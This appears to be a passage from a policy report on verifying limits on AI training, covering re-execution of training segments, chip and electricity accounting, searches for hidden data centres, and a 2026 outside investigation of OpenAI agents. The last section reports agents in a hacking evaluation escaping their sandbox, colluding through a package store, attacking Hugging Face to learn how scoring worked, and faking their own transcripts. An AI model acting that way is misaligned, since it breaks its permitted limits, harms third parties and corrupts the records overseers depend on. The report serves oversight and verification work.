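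Both rows assume that the same share of segments is false. At 1%, this means that the host misreported 21.6 hours of the run. The assumption is reasonable for violations that take a lot of computing, such as breaches of a cap, but a breach of a rule on data can be much smaller. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few pieces of data are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later. If that affects only one segment, the verifier has to repeat 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it, which takes 1,000 chips more than 23 years. Random re-execution is therefore much better suited to limits on computing than to rules on data.

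The 2.7-day estimate assumes that the run saved a million checkpoints. Training proceeds in steps, and a segment can't easily be shorter than one step. In the run that Donaghy and colleagues describe, a typical step took 28 seconds. At that pace, a 90-day run has about 278,000 steps, and checking 299 of them takes 9.7 days. Storage is also a constraint. At ten bytes per weight, including the running averages, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights fills 10 terabytes, so a million checkpoints would need 10 million terabytes.

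*The segments can run on the smaller cluster.* When 100,000 chips train together, groups of chips process different shares of the data at the same time. A cluster of 1,000 has to process these shares in turn and add up the results in the same order as the original run, so a segment that originally took 7.8 seconds takes 13 minutes. Loading a 10-terabyte checkpoint over a connection of 100 gigabits a second adds a little over 13 minutes. Shortening the segments further would therefore save little time unless the cluster could load the checkpoint for one segment while computing another.

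Nearly all of the 269 days are procedural delay, because segments can run in parallel on additional chips. Only the steps within a segment must run in order. With unlimited equipment, the inherent delay would be about as long as the host took to run one segment, at most 13 minutes plus loading time.

### What trials have measured

Published trials have been far smaller than the runs a treaty would cover. The largest appears to be by Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn, who trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100 chips for 27.8 days. The run in the example above uses nearly 7,000 times as many chip-hours.

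Two other groups allowed for small differences between the original training run and the repeated one. Nguyen and colleagues tested three very small networks. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company pays a provider to adapt an existing model and wants to know whether the provider did the work as agreed. One of the models tested was from Qwen3, a Chinese family of openly available language models.

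| Trial | Model | Difference allowed | Measured time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100,000 to 500,000 weights | A distance set from the verifier's repetitions of its own run | Under 1.5 seconds to spot-check a run; 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining for the whole procedure |
| Su and colleagues | Language, vision and image-generating models | A limit on gradient differences, set from honest runs on different chips | 14.3% more computing than unverified training, without the initial calibration |
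| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | None, every bit must match | Training about five times slower than with optimised software; about 6 seconds per step for fingerprints |

The high figure in the first row comes mostly from a complete run that the verifier carries out for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues used this run in a statistical test for unusual patterns in the gradients. The test detected strong manipulation of the training steps, but it could not tell invented runs with realistic statistics from honest ones. Only re-execution exposed the invented runs. A comparison run would not be feasible for a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, so the spot-check is the part of the method that could be useful at that size.

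Su and colleagues found that saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cut the amount to store and send by a factor of almost 2,000. But the verifier then has to repeat longer stretches of training, which slows the check, and small differences have more time to grow, which may require a looser tolerance. If a host saved evidence less often to reduce storage, the verifier's situation would therefore be closer to the upper row of the earlier table.

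Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long an audit takes, but by the formula, one H100 running the same software would need about five days to check 299 of the run's 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues saved full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor starting from a checkpoint might first have to repeat up to 99 steps before reaching the one being checked.

### Why honest runs do not match exactly

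Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. Different chips add in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. *Hawkeye* therefore concludes that an auditor can't simply compare outputs. The differences grow over many training steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that two models trained on different types of chip can end up with different weights even with the same data order and seed. It proposes that the host give the auditor extra information about rounding, so that the auditor can reproduce the same training run.

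Allowing a tolerance takes fewer resources but causes false alarms. Su and colleagues rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the settings stayed fixed, and up to 1.1% when they changed the data, the chips or other conditions. If each honest segment had a 0.5% chance of being rejected, a sample of 299 would produce at least one false alarm in 78% of honest runs. Repeating a 7.8-second segment takes the cluster another 13 minutes, but repeating a 13-minute segment takes it most of a day. If the cause is a difference between chip types, the repetition will fail too, and engineers will have to find out why.

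Exact reproduction avoids this argument, since any difference means something is wrong. Donaghy and colleagues achieved it by forcing all hardware to add in the same order. But their method slows training fivefold, so a 90-day run would take 450 days or need five times the chips. Hosts would be unlikely to accept this for their most valuable models. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the time spent on fingerprints by computing them on the AI chips themselves, but fingerprints account for only about a fifth of the time per step, so most of the slowdown would remain.

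### Missing records, secret code and outside tools

Long runs rarely go to plan. Donaghy and colleagues had to restart theirs several times because of engineering problems, and their software skipped ten steps after unusually large gradients. The records covered all of this because they had designed the run for auditing. They also used the steps repeated after each restart to confirm that the fingerprints matched. In an ordinary run, the verifier might have to work out from emails and repair logs which checkpoint the engineers restarted from. If a checkpoint is missing, the cluster has to start from an earlier one and repeat a longer stretch, and it can't repeat the segment without the order of the data.

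Hosts are also unlikely to let outsiders read their training code, which may contain some of their most valuable secrets. A trusted cluster protects the code, but engineers first have to get the code running there. Shavit suggests building a separate cluster for each type of AI chip to limit compatibility problems. Someone also has to check that the code does only what the host declared, and the verifier's experts can't do this without seeing it. Baker and colleagues would use automatic tests inside the cluster for part of this check.

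Secure areas built into some commercial chips could be an alternative to separate clusters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers of proprietary AI in which these areas recompute blocks of the training. Each block can be checked independently, so the work can be spread over many machines. But a government that owns the chips can take them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between today's commercial protection and protection against such an opponent as substantial but narrowing.

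Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is harder to repeat than pre-training. The run generates its own training data, so the host can't commit to the data beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this case. Repeating the attempts looks feasible, however, because Baker and colleagues identified six obstacles to reproducing a model's outputs exactly and found relatively straightforward remedies for each.

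Outside tools are a bigger problem. If the model searched the web or used another company's program during an attempt, the same request may return a different answer a month later. The host therefore has to record every answer as it arrives, and the cluster uses the recording during re-execution. Re-execution can confirm that the weights follow from the recorded answers, but not that the answers are genuine. To check that they are, inspectors would need the tool provider's logs or a device that recorded the traffic at the time, and getting the provider's logs could easily take longer than the computation.

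### Adding up the chip-hours

Even if every sampled segment passes, the host may have done a second run on the same chips, so the verifier also has to apply compute accounting to all the chip-hours. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes about 694,000 of those chip-hours, or 0.32%.

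One way to hide this run would be to add 694,000 chip-hours of invented training to the declared run. Re-execution can expose this, but the verifier needs to sample 931 segments instead of 299. If the declared run is divided into a million segments, re-executing that sample takes 8.4 days on 1,000 chips.

A host could also declare only real work but exaggerate how long it took. To rule this out, inspectors need to know how efficiently the chips worked. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with electricity meters on each server, and counting the declared operations from the model and code or by re-running portions with measuring software. They note that training commonly runs at around 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed. If the verifier expects 50% and an honest host manages only 40%, about 7.8 × 10^25 operations remain unexplained, enough for 78 runs at the draft's limit.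 If the verifier accepts 40% and the host secretly achieves 50%, the host can use the same number of operations for forbidden training. An uncertainty of ten percentage points is far too large for a threshold this low.

Timing the declared work on the trusted cluster would narrow the range only a little, because efficiency depends on the number of chips. Donaghy and colleagues ran ordinary training software at 40.5% of the theoretical maximum on 8 chips, but at only 26.6% on 48 chips with slow connections between the machines. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help the host reach the best efficiency it realistically can, possibly with compensation. This would make the accounts more accurate, but engineers would have to tune the host's system before anyone could complete them.

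Sensors could make the accounts less dependent on such estimates. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected training hidden among other work on a single chip after a median of three seconds. However, the method can fail unnoticed if the host runs training while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like.

### Checking during the run or afterwards

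A verifier who is present from the start can spread the work over the whole run and could discover a violation early enough to stop it. To check 299 segments in 90 days, the verifier has to check three or four a day. With 7.8-second segments, this would occupy the 1,000 chips for about 43 minutes a day, and the last results could be ready within a day of the end of training. With 13-minute segments, the verifier would need about 3,000 chips to keep up.

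Drawing samples during the run also makes storage manageable. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the host commits to its checkpoints in batches, the verifier draws a sample from each batch, and the host deletes the rest. This happens after each epoch, a complete pass through the data. Large language models may never finish one (Donaghy and colleagues stopped after 0.89 epochs), so an hourly draw would make more sense. The host in the example would then store about 4,600 terabytes at a time instead of 10 million. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a fixed number of draws over a run has a weakness, presumably because the host can count how many are left. The verifier could avoid this by deciding at random each hour how many segments to draw.

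Records made during training are also harder to dispute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre. Such a record would cover the answers that outside tools return during reinforcement learning.

A verifier who arrives after the run can use only the records the host kept. If the host saved one checkpoint an hour, the 90-day run has only 2,160 segments, and recomputing a sample large enough for 95% confidence would take 1,000 chips more than three years. Shavit suggests that a host could use its own data centre to recompute checkpoints between the saved ones when the verifier asks for them. This would shorten the segments the trusted cluster has to repeat, but it would take the host's chips away from other work, and nobody has shown that it would be safe against forgery.

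Without fingerprints from the time of training, even a perfect match shows only that the weights follow from the data and code in the transcript, not that the chips were doing this work on the dates in question. A verifier whose mandate begins in the middle of a run can check the remaining weeks as they happen, but for the earlier weeks it has to accept weaker evidence or ask the host to start the run over.

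## Searching for undeclared data centres

Even if every chip count and every re-executed segment at the declared sites passes, the host may have left a data centre off its list. Establishing that nothing had been left out was also the difficult part with South Africa's nuclear inventory and Iraq's concealed programmes.

Inspectors can't randomly sample sites they don't know about, so they have to look for the traces people leave when they buy chips, put up buildings, draw power and hire staff. A trace may surface in the first month, after five years or never, so the longer the verifier searches without finding a hidden site, the more confident it can be that there are none. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could each provide substantial evidence about hidden sites, and treat satellite images only as a supplement.

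### Following the chips

The verifier can add up the chips that factories produced for the host and the chips the host imported, then subtract those it exported or scrapped. If the total exceeds the number the host declared, some chips are unaccounted for. This works best for chips made after the agreement, because a secret factory would be hard to equip. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen note in Mint that each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors.

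Records of earlier sales are much worse. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China through 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate is the equivalent in computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. The difference between the ends of the range is enough to equip several very large undeclared data centres.

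Other methods don't narrow the estimates of China's chip stock much. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' stated stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Because estimates of China's total stock vary so widely, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers.

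Even an honest host would have trouble accounting for every chip. It can order companies to register their chips, but firms that bought smuggled ones have kept quiet about them and may stay quiet. The verifier would then find chips missing even though the government has no secret project.

Suppose 60,000 chips are missing. In the CNAS search, the average listing offered about 1,200 chips from sellers of servers and 400 from sellers of single cards. If the missing chips were sold in lots of those sizes, inspectors would have 50 to 150 sales to trace. If one team needs two weeks to follow a sale through resellers and customs papers, ten teams would need 10 to 30 weeks. More teams would shorten this, except where a reseller has closed or a foreign customs office is slow to answer.

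### Buildings and electricity

Epoch AI also maps data centres, and its methods give some idea of what outsiders can find without the host's help. Its researchers study satellite images, building permits and local legal documents to work out the cost, power and owner of each American site, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* explains that the best clue is the cooling equipment, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. The first 13 sites Epoch AI mapped held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025.

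Those sites were among the largest in a country with public building records, and nobody had hidden them from inspectors, although some American projects do use shell companies. In a more closed country, researchers would have to do without many of the documents, but they can still learn a good deal. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a firm that sells intelligence services, uses open sources to project Chinese capacity of more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), well above the official targets.

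Satellite images are better for finding a site than for counting its chips. Epoch AI is 80% confident that a site's true capacity lies between 66% and 150% of its estimate. For a site estimated to have 100,000 chips, that range is 66,000 to 150,000.

Obtaining and studying a new image takes days, but the image can reveal a site only once construction is visible. Large sites now take about a year to build. PurePC reported that xAI expected its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to be fully operational twelve months after construction began. *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026) relays an account of a visit to a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia, where the owner, Envision, completed the first 120 megawatts within a year. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 120 megawatts would supply 80,000 chips. A verifier that ordered monthly images would have about twelve chances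 to notice such a site before it opened.

A host could make an undeclared data centre harder to find by putting the chips in an existing factory or underground. Infrared images may still reveal the heat, but a steelworks is hot too. Several months of electricity readings can help distinguish a factory from a data centre, because a factory's consumption usually follows its shifts and orders, while a training run draws power day and night. However, the readings come from the host's own grid company, and they may leave out most of the power used by a site with its own wind turbines. Orders for transformers and cooling units are a useful cross-check, since the suppliers often have copies outside the host country.

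### People who know about the site

Inspectors can begin interviews in the first week. Suppose 50,000 people in the host country work on AI or build data centres, and 1% of them know about a hidden site. By the sampling formula, 299 random interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of these people. If they all lie and interviewers notice only one lie in ten, inspectors need 2,995 interviews for the same chance of catching at least one lie. Ten teams that each hold four interviews a day would finish 299 interviews in eight working days and 2,995 in 75. Both figures assume that the people at the hidden site are on the list from which inspectors draw, and a careful host would leave them off.

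Anyone who knows about an undeclared data centre can report it, even if they aren't on any list. If 500 people know and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. Baker and colleagues therefore regard the number and loyalty of the accomplices as decisive. A state that threatens its engineers' families can lower the chance for all of them at once, so a whistleblower programme also needs to offer a safe way to report and somewhere to go afterwards.

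Sources disagree about how many people a secret project needs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that building superintelligence would take a huge workforce, that leaks become more likely as more people know, and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expects companies to confine such work to a few teams, with AI systems doing research that people used to do. It also guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. If AI takes over much of the research, the second view is more plausible, and verifiers should expect fewer whistleblowers than the size of past weapons programmes would suggest.

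Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the host's permission. But the verifier may not be able to use what they learn. An agency that reveals how it knows about a site may lose its informant, and other governments have little reason to accept an accusation they can't check. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published by the CIA in March 2026, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but will also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so analysts will have more false leads to eliminate.

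### Visiting a suspect site

Once evidence suggests that a particular building is an undeclared data centre, inspectors can often confirm or rule this out in a one-day visit. They can see whether a hall contains thousands of AI chips without checking serial numbers or training records.

The notice period matters more than the length of the visit. By the rack count used earlier, 100,000 chips fill 1,389 racks. If the host can remove 100 racks a day, it needs two weeks to empty the site, and inspectors who arrive within two days will find most of the racks in place. A site with 1,000 chips has only 14 racks, which the host could remove overnight. The power lines and cooling would remain, but the host could explain them another way.

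A host can also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors could presume it indicates a more serious one, as in nuclear inspections. This is reasonable if the host agreed to it beforehand, but many of the suspected buildings will be military sites with other secrets, and negotiating managed access to them could add days or weeks.

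False leads take time as well. If satellite images and electricity data point to 200 buildings and each visit takes three days including travel, five teams need 120 days to see them all.

### How the chance of detection adds up

Suppose these sources together have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden site in any month, and that each month is independent of the others. The chance that the site is still secret after n months is 0.9^n, so the chance of detection is

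D = 1 − 0.9^n.

This comes to 72% after 12 months and about 95% after 28 months. Reaching a conclusion at 95% confidence would then take 28 months, regardless of how many inspectors worked at the declared sites.

In practice, the chances of detection in different months are not independent. A host that has hidden a data centre from satellites for a year probably chose a good hiding place, which will still be good the next year. The sources also tend to miss the same sites. If the chips are in an old factory with its own power plant, there is no construction site to photograph, no building permit to find and nothing unusual on the public grid.

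Suppose that half of all possible secret projects are careless, with a 19% chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1% chance. The average chance of discovery in the first month is again 10%.

| Months of searching | Chance of detection if every project faces 10% a month | Chance of detection if half face 19% and half face 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 52% |
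| 28 | 95% | 62% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | 85% |

In the right-hand column, the search finds nearly all the careless projects in the first two years but finds the careful ones slowly, taking 19 years to reach 95%. A verifier that estimated its success rate from early discoveries would expect to rule out the rest much sooner than it actually could.

A search that finds nothing should change the verifier's mind only as far as the search would have found something. Let s be the suspicion that a hidden site exists before the search begins. After a search with detection chance D that finds nothing, the suspicion is

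s(1 − D) / (s(1 − D) + 1 − s).

If the verifier initially puts the probability of an undeclared data centre at 20%, 28 months without a discovery reduce it to 1.3% under the middle column's assumptions, but only to 8.6% under the right-hand column's. A search that could not find the site would leave the probability at 20% however long it lasted. The verifier therefore has to test its methods before relying on a search that finds nothing, for example by having a friendly government hide some chips and timing how long the verifier's analysts take to find them.

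### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed estimates for a hidden AI project come from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would together track 98.5% of all AI chips, mostly by keeping them at audited sites. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the untracked 1.5% would come to about 3 million.

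The project's supplement on covert AI projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, even if American policy is competent, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before any allowance for later discovery, and one branch of the scenario uses 500,000.

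The authors think a project of this size would very likely be discovered after the deal. By 2040, eleven years after the deal, they expect to be very confident that none exists, because inspectors would have reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection only as a possibility and warn that governments could abuse it.

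The scenario allows for such a slow search on the expectation that a hidden project would also be slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting the computing power for research to a tenth would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips do AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 chips would have roughly a two-hundredth of that research total. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, the hidden project would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. Nobody has tested the ratio that far outside ordinary conditions.

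The advantage shrinks if everyone else has stopped. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author imagined a long halt during which a secret project with 100,000 chips keeps improving its algorithms. After ten years, it might be only a few years from fully automating AI research. The author thought the outcome wasn't obvious. A day after publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained.

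One participant in the discussion, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but didn't give a period. If the 70% applies to a ten-year halt, it corresponds to only 1% a month, the rate for the careful projects in the table above. The participant also noted that AI chips tend to fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a hidden project that couldn't buy replacements.

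These figures describe different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, detected or not, the scenario's range covers chips a state could divert unseen, and the 70% concerns the discovery of a working project. All of them rest heavily on judgement. They are also little help in estimating s, the suspicion before the search. The participant expected that if the United States and China were frightened enough to dismantle the industry, they would not try to cheat, but another replied that each could still gain power by cheating. If s were 2% instead of 20%, a verifier could reach the same confidence with a much weaker search.

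### Whether detection comes in time

The next table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes need for two kinds of run. The middle threshold is the 10^24-operation limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the last column uses the estimate of at least 290 million chip-hours for GPT-6 Astra.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for a run like GPT-6 Astra's |
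|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 29 days | 33 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3 days | 3.3 years |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 7 hours | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 750 megawatts | 1.4 hours | 24 days |

If the verifier has a 10% chance each month of discovering the site with 100,000 chips, it has a 34% chance of discovering it during a four-month run. If the search also covers a year of construction, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises to 81%. For a careful project with a 1% monthly chance of discovery, the chance over the same 16 months is 15%. If a visit and a decision take two months after discovery, a discovery in the last two months of the run is too late to stop it.

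Under the draft's limit, inspectors have no realistic hope of finding a training run at any of the larger sites. They have to find the chips before anybody uses them, so their most valuable evidence is the chip accounts and the year of construction work. Anything that lets a host skip construction, such as a suitable building left over from another industry, is dangerous because it removes some of that evidence.

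### Many small sites

A host could also divide the chips among many buildings. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a method from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for training across several data centres that uses bandwidth 100 times more efficiently. For the trillion-weight model discussed earlier, one exchange of gradients over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. With a hundredfold saving, it would take less than three minutes.

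If the host spreads 100,000 chips over 100 sites, each site has 1,000 chips and draws 1.5 megawatts, which is easy to overlook among ordinary factories. But if each site has a 1% chance of discovery in a month, there is a 63% chance that inspectors find at least one. Compared with a single site that has a 10% chance of discovery, splitting the project lowers the chance that inspectors find any site only if each small site's chance is below about 0.1%. Finding one small site would stop only a hundredth of the computing, although its staff, suppliers and network connections could lead inspectors to the others.

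Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen concede in Mint that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. They base their case for a pause instead on the fact that a training run well beyond GPT-6 Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips. They also say that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips.

The reply is convincing for the largest runs, whether the chips are in one place or many, because someone has to buy and power all of them. But the reply depends on the census. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000, is already in the range that Fithian and colleagues consider necessary, and these chips entered China when there was no agreement to evade. Until a census has located most of them, a verifier could be fairly confident that nobody is building a new site for such a run, but much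 less confident that nobody already has the chips.

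## Outside investigations of AI companies in 2026

The closest observed evidence of how long outsiders need to examine an AI company's records comes from investigations in the summer of 2026. They followed security tests in which AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own with software tools, attacked real organisations. None of the investigations tested whether a company had kept to a limit on training, but the investigators met obstacles that a treaty verifier would also meet, such as enormous logs, trade secrets and doubts about whether the company had handed over everything.

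### From the attack to the report

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two of its models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages in a shared store of software packages, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used the package store to exchange messages, of which about 700 joined the attack.

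The dates in the table come from their investigation, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent system | 3 |
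| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 8 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation, which begins that evening | 16 |
| 16 August | The investigators' third and last visit ends | 34 |
| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish their reports | 44 |

OpenAI connected the two events by comparing records. On 19 July, its security software flagged unusual activity in its network, with no visible link to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. Once both companies looked at the same evidence, they made the connection in about a day, though neither had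 made it in the week before. This is a reason for treaty verifiers to get records from suppliers and customers as well as from the host.

Hugging Face worked quickly from its own records. According to the security firm Elastic, it reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and published a technical timeline on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The three outside investigators were Wijk and Cotra from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

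On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added some 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. They therefore said in the draft they submitted on 1 August that they could not draw confident conclusions.

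Two days later, the investigators proposed a list of broader datasets that would show them all the relevant activity, but offered to continue without them if speed mattered more. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the data would have taken much more time. On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators began tracing messages back to the agents that had written them. The results suggested that most of the activity was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected another 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August.

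The larger set changed the findings. During the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, so that a command appeared to have produced a result it had not. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A verifier that stopped after the planned two days would have reported on time, but from less than a third of the relevant activity.

The 28 days from the agreement to publication divide roughly as follows, in whole days.

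| What happened | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, testing and writing | 29 July–1 August, 5–7 August, 15–19 August, 20–21 August | 10 |
| Arranging more data and the next visit | 2–5 August, 12–15 August | 6 |
| OpenAI's review of drafts | 1–2 August, 7–12 August, 19–20 August, 21–24 August | 10 |
| From OpenAI's last edits to joint publication | 24–26 August | 2 |

Company review and investigation partly overlapped. During its longest review, from 7 to 12 August, OpenAI also repeated the test of the transcripts and prepared the larger dataset, and the investigators revised their text while they waited for data. Even so, company review took as long as the investigation. The reviews, the waiting and much of the reading count as procedural delay.

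When OpenAI reviewed the report, the agreement let it remove any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

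On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for putting the investigators in this uncomfortable position. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. A treaty could grant such independence, but it would probably also have to let the host protect some secrets, so some review period would remain.

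### What three people can read

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

OpenAI limited how fast these agents could read, to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. OpenAI did not allow the report to include the exact length of the transcripts. If they averaged 5 million tokens, one search through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators ran twelve such searches, which would take about 33 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the last. A host could use a limit like this to slow down an inspection while still appearing to cooperate.

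The AI agents saved a lot of time but made the findings less certain. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators then had to check as best they could. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no instance of it. A treaty verifier should be very reluctant to read a host's records with the host's own model. The verifier could bring another model, but both sides would first have to agree on where to run it without exposing the records.

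*A test for missing records.* The investigators' method for estimating how much they had not seen may be the most useful one for future inspections. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the source of each. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely source of six more. With one failure in 100, they could be 95% confident that agents missing from their set had written no more than about 4.7% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

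Inspectors could do the same with chip-hours by drawing them at random from electricity or network records and asking the host which training run each belonged to. But coverage that is more than enough to reconstruct an attack, or to verify a cap on only the very largest models, would be too low to verify a strict cap. If inspectors could trace 95% of the 216 million chip-hours in the earlier 90-day example, the remaining 10.8 million would be enough for 15 runs at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations, but for less than a twentieth of a run like GPT-6 Astra's.

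The test sampled only what was on the board, so it could not reveal messages that had never been there. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' communication through the package store, but agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

The AI systems under investigation could have altered the records without the host's knowledge, whereas a verifier normally worries about forgery by the host. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, although the known cases involved small experiments and were easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. Fingerprints given to the verifier during a training run would protect against tampering by AI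 systems as well as by the host.

### What the investigators could not determine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what the agents did, how they reasoned and what they concealed. The review nominally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not question the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

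The agreement excluded several matters, including the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and how training had produced the behaviour. The last of these is the closest to an inspection of training, and would require examining training runs going back to at least May, when agents first left one another messages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The investigators answered a narrower set of questions in 28 days, and OpenAI had already admitted what happened.

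The investigators' 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report came out together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI for what happened before 7 July or after 13 July.

### Other investigations

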